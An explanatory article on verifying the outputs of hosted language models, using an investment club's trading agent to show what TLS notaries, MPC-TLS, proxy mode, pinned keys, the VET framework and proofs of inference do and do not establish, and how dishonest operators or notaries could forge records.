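# Trusted Execution Hosts and Pinned Notaries in Verifying AI Model Outputs

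## What does a record of an AI output prove, and whom must its reader trust?

Large language models mostly run on computers that belong to someone other than their users. A client program sends a prompt to the model's provider, whose machines compute an answer and send it back as text. The verification of AI outputs is the part of computer security that covers what anyone can later establish about such an exchange, including whether it took place and whether the answer came from the model that the provider advertises. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a preprint on proving the work of language models, lists what even the client cannot tell from the text it receives: which model produced it, whether the provider compressed the model more than advertised, whether the answer stops early, and whether the random choices behind it used the promised randomness. Someone who later reads a record of the exchange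 cannot tell these things either, and must also take the client's word for what was exchanged.

The problem became a practical one when people began to trust agents with money. Agents are programs that call a language model repeatedly and act on its answers. In *VET Your Agent*, a preprint from Oxford, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) report that developers have impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain, and that others allegedly manipulated outputs to advertise cryptocurrencies. They also built VeriTrade, a trading agent that attaches evidence to each decision. The difficulties are easier to see in a simpler trading agent.

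### A trading agent and its record

Suppose an investment club runs a program that asks a hosted model every morning whether to buy a certain share. The club publishes a record of each exchange so that members can check that the model, rather than the treasurer, made the choice. One morning's record has six fields: the endpoint (the internet address where the provider's model accepts requests), the model name, the request (the club's cash, the latest price and the question), the response ("Buy"), a host name ("trader-07") and a notary's signature.

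Four parties produce or check these fields. Trader-07 is the *orchestration host*, the machine that runs the agent's own code, which builds the prompts, calls the provider and acts on the answers. The *inference host* is the machine, usually the provider's, that runs the model. Both are *execution hosts*, machines that run a step whose result goes into the record. The *notary* is a third party that takes part in the connection while it is open and signs a short value that fixes what passed over it. The *verifier* is whoever checks the record, here a club member. "Host" also covers the person or company who controls the machine, because the machine itself has no motives.

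A *hash* function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string. Changing one character of the request gives a completely different hash. Publishing the hash of a file therefore ties the publisher to that file, since anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and compare. A value with this effect is called a *commitment*. A hash alone does little to hide data that is easy to guess. If the answer can only be "Buy" or "Hold", a reader can hash both words and see which one matches. When a commitment must keep the data secret, the publisher adds a random string to the data before hashing it.

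The holder of a private key can compute a *digital signature* over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits both the key and the exact message. A valid signature shows that someone in control of the private key signed the message, but not that the message is true. An *attestation* is a signed statement by a witness or a device about what it observed, so it is only as trustworthy as its signer. According to *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless*, a post by the notary software project TLSNotary, a notary attests that it took part in a genuine session with a particular server and adds commitments to what the two sides exchanged.

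### What each field establishes

The bytes sent and received in one session form its *transcript*, and the notary's signature covers a commitment to that transcript. A member who trusts the notary therefore knows that a server in control of the provider's address received this request and returned this response. The member doesn't know which machine produced the response, because the provider may run many computers behind that address or pass the request to another company.

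The request shows what somebody asked, but not whether the price quoted in it was correct. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a weather report. Evidence can show that the report came from a named website, but not that it is raining in New York. The request also does not show that the club's published program composed it. The treasurer could have typed it by hand and added a hint that buying would be wise. Grigor and colleagues partly address this problem with an identity document for the agent, which lists hashes of the code that builds requests and the code that reads responses. Their verifier rejects a transcript that does not fit that code.

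The response shows one answer that the server gave, but the server may have given others. If the model answers "Buy" one time in ten, a treasurer who asks twenty times has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one "Buy", which he can publish with a genuine signature. He can also republish last month's answer. Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, notes that research on security protocols uses "authenticity" to mean integrity plus freshness, and gives the example of an unaltered cheque that is too old to cash. The club's record has integrity but lacks freshness. Grigor and colleagues concede both weaknesses in their system, and suggest cryptographic timestamps or public random values to guard against replay.

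The model name is part of the transcript, so nobody can alter it afterwards without detection, but this doesn't prove that the named model produced the output. Some providers return a further identifier. xAI's *Fingerprint*, a page of developer documentation, describes a value in every response that identifies the current state of the backend's configuration. The server writes this value itself, so it can help a client notice a change only if the server reports it honestly. The sample identity document in *VET Your Agent* has the same limit. It names a model, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, next to the notary's public key. The verifier checks the transcript against the key, checks that it fits the listed code, and compares the published output with the one in the response, but none of these checks shows which model ran.

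The host name is even weaker evidence. It was not part of the conversation with the provider, so the notary's signature does not cover it, and whoever assembled the record typed it in. The run of the agent's code on trader-07 is *recorded but unproved*, meaning that the evidence identifies the step but contains nothing to show that it happened correctly. The model's computation is also recorded but unproved, although the model's name is better protected than the host's.

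The notary's signature is evidence only if the member knew beforehand which public key belongs to the notary. Verifiers therefore use a *pinned key*, one fixed in advance in their configuration. Without it, the treasurer could invent a notary, generate a new key pair and sign whatever he liked.

### Where the bytes came from, and what computed them

"The provider's model answered 'Buy'" runs together two claims that need different evidence. The weaker one is about origin: a given server, on receiving x, sent back y. The full claim is about computation:

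y = F(W, x, r)

Here W stands for the weights, the numbers produced by training that distinguish one model from another. The input x is everything the model reads, including any hidden instructions that the provider places before the client's text. The randomness used in sampling is r, and F is the procedure that turns W, x and r into an answer. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats the process.

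The randomness in sampling can decide the trade. Suppose the weights give "Buy" a probability of 0.3 and "Hold" 0.7, and the software answers "Buy" whenever a number r between 0 and 1 is below 0.3. If r is 0.62, the only correct answer is "Hold". A server that can choose r could pick 0.1 and get "Buy" while still running the advertised model. Solberg therefore requires weights fixed by a public commitment and a seed that the server did not choose, derived in part from a number the client supplies. He also makes the stopping rule part of the statement. Otherwise any opening fragment of a correct answer would count as correct, and "Buy only if the price falls below 40" could be cut to "Buy".

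Allen and colleagues call the two properties data integrity and computational integrity. Neither implies the other. A provider under pressure of cost might route the club's request to a smaller model, in which case the origin is genuine and the computation is not what the record suggests. Conversely, if the weights are public, the treasurer could run the model correctly at home and present the result as the provider's reply. The equation would hold and the provider would never have heard of the request. (And both claims could be true of terrible investment advice.)

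*VET Your Agent* secures only the weaker claim, that the transcript is genuine. Grigor and colleagues treat the orchestration host as the adversary and assume that every outside service, including the model's provider, behaves according to its specification. This is a sensible way to divide the problem because their goal is to stop agent operators from faking their agents. But a reader who overlooks the assumption will mistake a genuine transcript for proof that the provider ran the computation correctly.

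### Proof in the cryptographic sense

To establish the full claim without relying on the provider's word, the record would need a *proof of inference*, a cryptographic proof that a committed model produced a stated output from a stated input. "Proof" here has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech: evidence that a verifier can test by calculation, regardless of who supplied it. TLSNotary objects that people also use the word for notarised transcripts, which are usually attestations.

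Such proofs are probabilistic. Each has a *soundness error*, the probability that a false statement passes verification. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, stresses that this error has an explicit bound and that repetition reduces it. If one round of random questions lets a false statement through one time in three, twenty independent rounds let it through about once in 3.5 billion. For the interactive form of *Sable*, Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ per round of the protocol, or about one in 10³¹. The form that a server would send has no live questioner, so a cheat can keep trying in private, and the bound grows with the number of attempts. After 2⁶⁰ attempts it is 2⁻⁴³, or about one in nine trillion. These figures are the developer's own and cover only the mathematics. A bug in the verifier's software could still let a false statement through.

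A proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Formally, a simulator that does not know the secret must be able to produce imitation proofs that no efficient observer can distinguish from real ones, which means the real ones cannot be leaking the secret. *Sable* lacks this property. Each of its proofs exposes a few encoded weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model. This does no harm if the weights are public, but it makes *Sable* unsuitable for a provider that wants to keep them secret.

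### A test for trusted roles

In security engineering, the word "trusted" marks a point of exposure, whereas in ordinary English it is a compliment. Anderson follows the US National Security Agency (NSA) in defining a trusted component as "one whose failure can break the security policy" and a trustworthy component as one that won't fail. In his example, an NSA employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy.

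For records of AI outputs, this definition means that a party holds a *trusted role* if it alone could make a false record pass, even if it is honest. Which parties hold trusted roles depends on the claim at issue and on what the verifier checks.

Without a notary, the orchestration host could fabricate the whole transcript. An honest notary prevents it from inventing the provider's reply, so the reader no longer has to trust the host about the origin of the bytes. The reader must still trust it for everything the signature does not cover: the host name, the program that actually ran, and the answers left out. More cryptography elsewhere does not necessarily change this. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a design for auditing AI systems with zero-knowledge proofs, still assumes that the host executing its scripts does not tamper with its own software, and states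 that such auditing relocates trust without eliminating it.

The inference host cannot falsify the origin of its own reply, because anything it sends does come from it, but it can make false claims about the computation. Unlike the treasurer, the notary can act as the client, invent a conversation and sign it, and nothing in the club's record would reveal the forgery. Since the record has no separate evidence of the computation, a member who accepts the invented reply as genuine will also believe that the model produced it.

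A reader can easily overlook that she must also trust the verifier. If a member runs the checking software on her own computer, tampering with it would deceive only herself. If she relies on a web page that shows a green tick, she must trust whoever runs that page and whoever supplied the pinned key. Solberg makes the same point about proofs of inference: the reference values for the model must never come from the server being checked, because that server could then choose which function it proves.

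The test concerns what one party could do alone. If the club required signatures from two independent notaries, neither could pass off a false session without the other, though the two could still conspire. Evidence about the computation also changes whom the reader must trust. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares the options: special hardware requires trust in its manufacturer and in the implementation; repeated execution requires one honest provider among several; statistical fingerprints of the computation add little overhead but give weaker guarantees; and cryptographic proofs avoid trust in hardware but add a lot of overhead.

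The club has none of these. For its record as it stands, with one notary and no evidence about the computation, the test gives these results:

| Party | Could it alone fake the origin of the reply? | Could it alone fake the model's computation? | A lie it could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration host | No, if the notary is honest | No, if the notary and the inference host are honest | "We asked only once, and our published program did the asking." |
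| Inference host | No | Yes | "The model named here produced this answer." |
| Notary | Yes | Yes, by inventing the reply | "I witnessed this session with the provider." |
| Verifier run by someone else | Yes | Yes | "The signature is valid." |
| Verifier run by the reader | No | No | None that would deceive anyone else |

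## Why can a client not prove a web session without a witness?

The club's record needs a notary because the client could forge a saved web session. Trader-07 reaches the provider over HTTPS, the protocol that secures ordinary web browsing. HTTPS lets a client check that it has the right server and that nobody altered the reply on the way. But the client also holds every key it would need to write the server's side of the conversation itself, so the treasurer would prove nothing by saving the encrypted session and showing it to the members.

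### What TLS proves to the client

HTTPS uses TLS (Transport Layer Security) to set up a protected channel between two computers. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, divides TLS into a handshake and a record protocol. In the handshake, the client and server exchange random numbers and fresh public keys, from which each side calculates the same secret keys. An eavesdropper who saw every message could not calculate them. The server also sends a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches that a public key belongs to the provider's domain. The server then signs the handshake with the matching private key.

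That signature covers the handshake and nothing after it. The record protocol protects the request and the response with the shared secret keys instead. For each record (a chunk of data m), the sender encrypts m and calculates a tag:

t = MAC(k, m)

Here k is a key that both sides hold, and MAC stands for message authentication code. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the record if the result differs from the tag it received. Someone on the network who doesn't know k cannot change "Hold" to "Buy" without causing a mismatch.

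The same key, k, both makes and checks tags, whereas a signature is made with a private key and checked with a public one. TLS uses a separate key for each direction, but the client and server must each hold both keys, since otherwise the client could not check the server's reply. When trader-07 receives a record with a valid tag, the treasurer can reason that only two machines have k and that his own machine didn't write the record, so the server did. A club member can accept that only two machines have k but can't confirm that the treasurer's machine didn't write the record.

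### Forging a "Buy"

Suppose the model answers "Hold", but the treasurer wants to buy. He has completed a genuine handshake with the provider and received a genuine record with the tag MAC(k, "Hold"). He deletes the record, encrypts "Buy" with the same key, calculates MAC(k, "Buy") and files the result in its place. Then he gives the members the handshake, the keys and the records. The certificate and the provider's signature on the handshake are real, and the tag on "Buy" is correct. No test of the file can reveal the forgery, because the provider could have sent exactly these bytes if its model had answered "Buy". TLSNotary's *FAQ* gives the same explanation of why a TLS checksum is not evidence for a third party.

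The provider can also exploit this weakness. Ritzdorf, Wüst and colleagues (2018) point out in *TLS-N* that a sender can deny having sent a message when the recipient could have made the tag. If the model had answered "Buy" and the trade had gone badly, the provider could deny the answer, and an honest treasurer could not prove otherwise. Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation.

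More cryptography after the session does not help. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram et al., 2019) considers a client that records its encrypted traffic and then proves in zero-knowledge that the traffic decrypts to a certain reply with valid tags, but rejects this design because the client had the keys and could have encrypted anything. The treasurer could truthfully prove that the forged record decrypts to "Buy" and has a valid tag, but the proof would not show who wrote the record. Publishing a hash of the traffic the moment the session ended would not help either, since the treasurer had the keys before the reply arrived.

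### Early remedies

A remedy therefore has to act while the session is open. TLSNotary, which brings a third party into the connection, grew out of ideas on a Bitcoin forum, according to the podcast Zero Knowledge. Nethermind's *TLS Notary* dates the first version to 2014 and notes it worked only with TLS 1.1 and older. Town Crier used a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor, to fetch web data and sign it with a key the machine's owner could not access. Its users had to trust that Intel had properly implemented this hardware, known as SGX. Ritzdorf and colleagues proposed that servers sign their conversations, which requires every server to change its software. Zhang and colleagues presented DECO as the first system to work with modern TLS without special hardware or the server's cooperation.

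These designs have needed security fixes. *DiStefano* (Celi, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers have since shown some of DECO's cryptographic components to be insecure, and that DECO's security proof covers only TLS 1.2. TLSNotary's developers began rebuilding their software in 2022, and TLSNotary's *Introduction* says they archived the older versions because of a security vulnerability.

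### Splitting the key: MPC-TLS

In TLSNotary's default mode, MPC-TLS, the notary prevents the forgery by holding part of the key. For example, if the key is a number from 0 to 99, say 57, Trader-07 could hold 81 and the notary 76. The key is the last two digits of their sum, 157. A machine that knows only its own share can't rule out any possible key. The two machines use their shares through *multi-party computation* (MPC), a family of methods that let several parties calculate a result from secret inputs without showing one another those inputs.

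The shares come from the handshake itself. Modern TLS uses a public point G on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply G by a secret number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the product. The server picks a secret s and sends sG. In an ordinary session the client would pick one secret of its own. Here trader-07 picks p, the notary picks n, and trader-07 sends the server the combined value (p + n)G. The server multiplies this by s as usual and gets

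s(p + n)G = p(sG) + n(sG)

Trader-07 can calculate only the first term on the right and the notary only the second, so neither can calculate the sum alone. To the server, the two appear as one client with one public key, so the provider does not have to install or agree to anything.

The session then runs in this order:

1. In the handshake, trader-07 and the notary obtain their shares of the secret and use MPC to turn them into shares of the traffic keys. Most of the difficulty lies here, because TLS derives its keys by repeated hashing. Zhang and colleagues needed a circuit with 779,213 AND gates, the logical operations by which cryptographers measure such a calculation.
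2. For the request, trader-07 contributes the text, both machines contribute their key shares, and the joint calculation produces an encrypted record with a valid tag. Trader-07 sends it to the provider. The notary has not seen the question, and trader-07 has not learned the key.
3. When the reply arrives, trader-07 commits to the session by sending the notary the encrypted records in both directions.
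4. The notary releases its key shares. Trader-07 can now check the tag on the reply by itself and prove statements about what the records contain.
5. The notary signs an attestation containing commitments to the data and to the server's identity.

The treasurer must commit to the session's records before the notary releases its share of the key. When he commits, he cannot calculate MAC(k, "Buy"), because he has only half of k. If he gives the notary an invented record anyway, its tag will almost certainly fail once the two halves are combined. After the release he can forge records freely, but the notary already has the real ones. If the notary released its share first, he could forge a record with a valid tag and commit to that. Zhang and colleagues prove that forging the commitment would require forging a TLS tag without the key. Their proof also requires a fresh key for every session,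 since a key released after one session could otherwise be used to forge records in the next.

DECO's basic design handles sessions in which the client sends all its requests before reading any reply, but an agent often needs one reply before it can write the next request. Celi and colleagues therefore let the client and the notary jointly decrypt replies during the session. The notary still withholds its shares until the client has committed.

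The notary in MPC-TLS doesn't learn what the parties said or, in TLSNotary's version, which server trader-07 contacted. The member later checks the provider's certificate against the server identity, which the notary signed without seeing it. The notary does see the time of the session, the number of round trips and the length of each message. Length matters for the club because "Buy" is one letter shorter than "Hold". If the rest of the reply has a constant length, the notary can read the decision from the size of the record.

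TLSNotary supports only TLS 1.2, which Rescorla's TLS 1.3 standard formally supersedes. As of May 2026, PSE, the Ethereum Foundation lab that develops TLSNotary, listed its work on TLS 1.3 as paused on its roadmap. A club that used TLSNotary would therefore depend on the provider still accepting TLS 1.2. Celi and colleagues built DiStefano specifically for TLS 1.3.

### Carrying the connection: proxy mode

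The joint calculation sends far more data between client and notary than the session itself contains. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster arrangement in which trader-07 keeps the whole key and performs an ordinary handshake with the provider. Every packet passes through the notary, which records the encrypted traffic but cannot read it. The treasurer could still forge a "Buy" on his own machine, but he could not insert it into the notary's log, because the notary recorded that log from its own connection to the provider.

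The log alone does not prove what the provider wrote, because decrypting the same bytes with a different key gives a different text. The treasurer might pick a key that gives a favorable text and present it as the real one. To rule this out, trader-07 proves in zero-knowledge after the session that the traffic keys follow from the secret established in the handshake. TLS ends each handshake with "Finished" messages, whose contents depend on that secret and on everything the two sides have exchanged so far. If the values derived in the proof match the Finished messages in the log, trader-07 has used the right secret. Finally, the notary checks the tags on the server's records, which ties the reply to the same keys.

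All of this assumes that the notary's connection ends at the provider. According to TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, an adversary who can redirect that connection to an impostor can fool the notary. The adversary could do so by corrupting DNS, which translates domain names into addresses, or BGP, which routes traffic between networks.

The provider's certificate doesn't rule out tampering on the network path, because the client, whose honesty is in question, has the session keys. If the client is a treasurer, an accomplice on the path could let the genuine handshake through, get the keys from him, and replace "Hold" with a correctly tagged "Buy" before the record reached the notary. Every later check would succeed. In MPC-TLS, the treasurer already controls the path to the provider, but this gains him nothing because he lacks the full key.

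In proxy mode, the notary also sees which server the client is using, and the server sees the notary's address instead of the client's. Some websites block data-centre addresses. TLSNotary says a common workaround is to route traffic through a home connection, but warns that this adds another intermediary the notary must trust. It recommends MPC-TLS for financial proofs, which would include proofs of the club's trades.

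### Showing part of a transcript

The club would not want to publish its full transcript, because the request states how much cash the club has and contains an API key, a password that anyone could use to run up charges on the club's account. *Selective disclosure* lets the treasurer reveal some parts of a notarised transcript and hide the rest. During the session, trader-07 makes separate commitments to different parts of the text, and the notary signs them without seeing the text. Later, the treasurer opens the commitments to the question and the answer and leaves the others closed.

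At this stage, zero-knowledge proofs show that the revealed text matches what trader-07 committed to during the session, so the treasurer cannot reveal a doctored extract. They can also prove a fact about text that stays hidden, for example that the club's cash covered the price of the shares. Neither use requires the member to trust the notary more than she already did when she accepted the signed commitments.

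A faithful extract can still mislead. If the model writes "I would not Buy at this price", the treasurer can reveal only the word "Buy" and prove that the provider sent it. Zhang and colleagues call the missing property *context integrity*. In their example, a bank customer sends customer service a message containing the text of a $5,000 balance, views the message in the same session, and then reveals that line as though it came from his statement. They prevent this by having the client also prove, still in zero-knowledge, that the extract comes from the right place in the reply's structure.

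Language models make this trick easier, because a client can usually get one to repeat any text. The treasurer could ask for an explanation that includes the line "answer": "Buy". Web data formats normally mark quotation marks inside a longer text with an extra character, so a verifier can tell such a line from a real field if it checks the structure instead of only searching for the words. Blacked-out parts of the request are just as risky, since one of them might contain the instruction to answer "Buy". The members would do better to decide in advance which fields the treasurer may hide.

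### Why outsiders must still trust the witness

Both modes stop a dishonest client from fooling an honest notary, but the members did not take part in the session. In a June 2026 post, TLSNotary argues that every current protocol of this kind (known as "zkTLS") produces a *designated-verifier proof*, which convinces only the verifier that took part in producing it. The notary knows that it did not help the treasurer cheat, but nobody else can tell this from the evidence.

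Together, the treasurer and the notary hold both halves of the key, so they can carry out the forgery that the treasurer could originally carry out alone. They open a real connection to get the provider's signature on a handshake, which anybody can do. Then they combine their shares, write a "Buy", and calculate its tag, and the notary signs the result. In proxy mode, forgery is even easier because the notary can write whatever it wants into its own log.

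No later proof can fix this. The pair could add a zero-knowledge proof that the records decrypt correctly, that the tags are valid and that the extract matches the commitments, but all these statements are true of the invented session, so the pair can prove them without cheating. The member wants to know whether the provider wrote the record, and ordinary TLS leaves no evidence of this that the two holders of the key could not have made themselves.

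Verifying these proofs on a blockchain still requires trusting the notary, although developers sometimes claim otherwise. A smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) cannot take part in a TLS handshake, so according to TLSNotary it can only check the notary's signature and whatever follows from it. The contract relies on a pinned key for the notary.

TLSNotary's argument comes from a developer's blog post and is not a theorem, but it holds for any server that runs unmodified TLS and signs only the handshake. It is also consistent with the formal security definition in *DECO*, which covers a dishonest client or a dishonest verifier, but not both at once. The argument would not apply to a server that signed its own responses, because a dishonest client and verifier would lack the server's private key. It would still apply if the witness ran inside a TEE. TLSNotary counts this as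 trust in a witness, with weaker privacy if the hardware has access to the unencrypted data.

A member who doesn't want to trust a notary can act as the notary herself. She runs the software on her own computer while trader-07 asks its question, and she needs no signature because she took part in the session. She has to be free at that hour, and the other members must still decide whether to believe her, as they would any other notary. If each of them insisted on a separate session, the club would have to ask the model the question once per member. Because the model samples its answers at random, some members might witness a "Buy" and others a "Hold".

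## What does a pinned notary guarantee, and how can it fail?

A club member who cannot witness every session has to decide in advance whose signature she will accept, and she builds that decision into her software by pinning the notary's public key. A valid signature under that key shows that someone who held the matching private key signed a commitment to the transcript. She can conclude that the provider sent the bytes in the transcript only if the notary followed the protocol, nobody else had its private key, and the protocol had no flaw that lets a client cheat an honest notary. She cannot check any of these conditions from the record.

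VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), a framework by Grigor and colleagues, lets agents pin a notary's key in this way. It secures most of what surrounds the key, so most of its remaining weaknesses are common to pinned notaries.

### An identity document for an agent

In VET, an agent consists of a core (the language model) and tools (the outside services it may call). The identity document has an entry for each. In the sample document, the core's entry contains the endpoint, the model's name, two hashes that fix the code for building requests and reading responses, the TLSNotary protocol version, and the notary's public key. The entry for a price feed relies instead on agreement among a committee of seven machines. The agent's ID is a hash of the whole document, so changing the notary or the prompt template changes the ID.

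Suppose the club adopts this scheme. Its request-building code puts the share price and the club's cash into a fixed question, and its reading code takes the answer from the right field of the response. When the treasurer publishes "Buy" with a notarised transcript, a member's software makes three checks:

1. It checks the signature against the notary's key in the identity document, and confirms that the request and response come from a genuine session with the provider's domain.
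2. It checks that the request is one the listed code would build, and runs the listed reading code on the response.
3. It accepts the record if the result matches the published "Buy".

With the second check, members don't have to trust trader-07 for these steps. Both programs are deterministic, so the same input gives the same output on any machine. A member can run them on her own computer and get what trader-07 should have got, even if trader-07 ran them dishonestly or not at all. If the treasurer typed the request by hand and added a hint that buying would be wise, it would differ from the request the member rebuilds, and her software would reject it.

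Rebuilding the request shows how it follows from its inputs, but not that the inputs were right. If the price comes from a tool with its own evidence, the member can check the price too. If the treasurer enters the cash balance himself, he can choose a figure that makes buying look sensible. The member also needs to see the text she runs the code on. Blacking out the API key does no harm, but if the treasurer hides part of the prompt, she needs a separate proof that the hidden part fits the template. A hash identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is correct, so somebody has to read it at least once.

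### What the composition theorem promises

An agent's record combines evidence of several kinds, and each kind withstands some adversaries but not others. Let Adv_core be the set of adversaries against whom the evidence about the core is secure, and Adv_1 to Adv_n the corresponding sets for the n tools. The main theorem of Grigor and colleagues states that the combined system is secure against

Adv_agent = Adv_core ∩ Adv_1 ∩ … ∩ Adv_n

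The symbol ∩ denotes the adversaries common to every set, so the whole is secure only against adversaries that every component withstands. This is because, if the verifier accepts a false record whose steps fit together, at least one component proof must be a forgery. The probability of this is at most the sum of the component proofs' forgery probabilities.

VeriTrade, a trading agent, fetches prices from the data service CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket, a prediction market. It then asks Claude Haiku 4.5 for a decision and trades on the exchange CoW Swap. A notary witnesses the calls to the model. The calls for market data pass through a TEE proxy, a program inside protected hardware (here Intel's TDX) that forwards each request and attests to the reply. The proxy handles all of this traffic unencrypted, which does no harm when the data is public.

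An attacker who steals the notary's key can invent a decision, and one who breaks the TDX proxy can invent a price on which an uncompromised model then bases a genuine "Buy". The theorem protects against neither attack. Adding another tool can only shrink the set of adversaries that the agent withstands. If the notary has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt and the proxy has a 2 per cent chance, the chance that at least one is corrupt is at most 7 per cent.

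### The cost of a notarised call

Grigor and colleagues timed calls to five models from a rented machine in Google's cloud. In each round of a conversation, the agent sent a new 500-byte message and received about a kilobyte back. A model's API usually doesn't store the conversation between calls, so each request also had to include all of it so far. The table gives their measurements in seconds per call. The last column is the difference between the direct call and round 32.

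| Model | Direct call | Through a TEE proxy | Notarised, round 1 | Notarised, round 32 | Slowdown in round 32 | Extra time in round 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 | 3.35× | 5.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 | 3.67× | 4.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 | 1.93× | 4.27 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 | 7.89× | 5.19 |
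| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 | 6.70× | 5.13 |

The preprint's abstract describes the overhead as "typically under 3×". That holds for every model in round 1, but by round 32 four of the five exceed it. The extra time is about the same for all five, between four and a little over five seconds, because it depends on transcript length, not model size. The ratio is therefore highest for the fastest models. The round 32 ratios may also be somewhat too high, since the direct times come from a single short message, and a direct call with 32 rounds of history would take longer.

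These times depend on how the agent opens its connections. One method keeps a single long connection to the provider, so the notary and the client must prepare in advance for all the data it might carry. In the tests, this preparation took 9.8 seconds, and the connection was full after six messages. The faster method opens a new connection for each message while the previous one is still in progress, which cut the setup to about 1.5 seconds.

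The self-hosted notaries accepted at most 64 kilobytes in each direction, and the request alone reached about 47 kilobytes by round 32. An agent that gives its model long reports to read would need a higher limit and would wait longer. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising the older parts of a conversation to keep it short.

In VeriTrade, a notarised decision took 5.80 seconds on average, compared with 4.20 seconds through a TEE proxy. TLSNotary has since reported speed-ups of 8 to 16 per cent in alpha.14, two releases after the one VeriTrade pins. A club that trades once a morning would hardly notice the delay, even without the speed-up.

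### Dishonest notaries and stolen keys

All these results assume that the notary follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn about the data. If the notary colludes with the treasurer, the two can invent a session that passes all three checks. The identity document doesn't protect members from this, because it contains the notary's key but no evidence of who controls it. TLSNotary's software lets anyone run a notary, and Grigor and colleagues ran their own for most of their tests, which is fine for measuring speed. But a treasurer who writes the club's identity document could pin the key of a notary he runs himself. Members have to learn from another source who owns the key and whether the owner has reasons to help the treasurer.

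A thief who copies the notary's private key can, without an accomplice, forge and backdate records of sessions between any server and any agent whose readers pin that key. Once the theft is discovered, readers must doubt old records too, because they can't tell a backdated forgery from a genuine record made before the theft. They can trust an old record only if evidence independent of the notary shows that it predates the theft. For instance, the club could publish a hash of each day's record on a public blockchain.

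Even an honest notary with a safe key can sign false records if the protocol has a flaw. PageSigner was an older client program for TLSNotary. According to TLSNotary's *Notary server for PageSigner*, someone discovered on 19 July 2023 that PageSigner let a client create arbitrary proofs, and the developers archived the server software two days later. The old signatures still match the notary's key, but a reader can no longer infer anything from them. It therefore helps to put the protocol version in the identity document, as VET does, so that a verifier can reject versions with known flaws, as long as somebody keeps its list of flaws up to date.

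### Replacing a key and losing a notary

Careful organisations replace their signing keys from time to time, to limit what a thief could do with an old one. Members must then keep the old public key to check earlier records, and learn the new one from someone they trust. In VET, the agent's ID is a hash of a document that contains the notary's key, so a new key changes the ID, as does upgrading to a new version of the protocol. Someone then has to declare that the new agent continues the old one. The obvious person is the agent's operator, but VET treats the operator as the adversary. The notary could use its old key to sign the new one, but a thief who had stolen the old key could use it to sign a false replacement.

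A notary can also shut down. Grigor and colleagues ran their benchmarks with a public notary hosted by PSE, the lab behind TLSNotary. That service has shut down, according to TLSNotary's *Notary Server (Deprecated)*. The developers had already removed the notary server from the project in the alpha.13 release so they could focus on the core libraries. An agent that pinned the hosted notary's key can no longer produce new records under its existing ID.

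Anyone who saved the notary's public key can still check its old records. But software that still pins that key will also accept new signatures from whoever now holds the private key, and the notice does not mention what happened to the private key. Verifiers would do well to give each pinned key an end date. Enforcing that date again requires independent evidence of when a record was made, since anyone with the private key could backdate one.

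The closure also weakens an argument in VET. Grigor and colleagues argue that relying on a notary is a strictly weaker assumption than relying on a TEE, because the notary can be a public service, run inside a TEE, or consist of several independent parties. Their public and TEE-hosted examples were both PSE services at the address that has since shut down, and their multi-party example is a blog post that sketches a design. A club that wanted an outside notary now would have to persuade some organisation to run one with TLSNotary's libraries or a copy of the old server. PSE still describes TLSNotary as on its way to version 1.0.

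### Old answers and unwanted answers

None of VET's three checks covers when an output was produced. If the treasurer republishes last month's "Buy", it passes again unless the price or another detail in the request shows that it is old.

To prevent this, the club can set an earliest and a latest time for a session. The code that builds the request can include an unpredictable number in it, such as that morning's output from a public randomness service (Grigor and colleagues mention one called Drand). The treasurer could not have sent that request before the number appeared. According to TLSNotary, a notary can also see the time of the session, so it can sign that time. Members could then reject any session that ended more than, say, ten minutes after the number came out.

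The treasurer can still ask many times in ten minutes. VET's definition of an authentic output requires only that some valid run of the agent produced it, so if the treasurer makes twenty runs and one produces "Buy", that "Buy" is authentic. Grigor and colleagues leave this problem to future work on what they call host-independent autonomy.

The club could partly solve this by agreeing that only the first session after the random number counts, that a morning without a record means no trade, and that the notary must number the club's sessions so that gaps are visible. The notary would then have to recognise the club as a customer and refuse to serve it under other names. Broken connections would still make the rules hard to enforce. IPTF, an Ethereum privacy project, points out that a dropped round in the joint calculation forces the session to restart. A treasurer who dislikes an answer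 could therefore restart the session and blame the network.

### Several notaries

If one notary may be corrupt, the club can ask for signatures from several. TLSNotary (2023) proposed that a verifier require attestations from every notary in a group, so that one honest member is enough to stop a forgery. In June 2026, TLSNotary described a less strict M-of-N rule, under which the verifier pins N keys and accepts a record once M of their owners have signed it.

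Take a 3-of-5 rule and suppose that each notary is corrupt with a probability of 5 per cent, independently of the others. The treasurer can forge a record if at least three of the five are corrupt, which has a probability of

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The first term covers the ten ways in which exactly three notaries can be corrupt, and the other two cover four and five corrupt notaries. The terms add up to about 0.12 per cent, or one in 860, compared with one in 20 for a single notary. Requiring all five signatures would make forgery even less likely but would be much less convenient, because if each notary is offline on 5 per cent of mornings, at least one of the five will be missing on 23 per cent of them.

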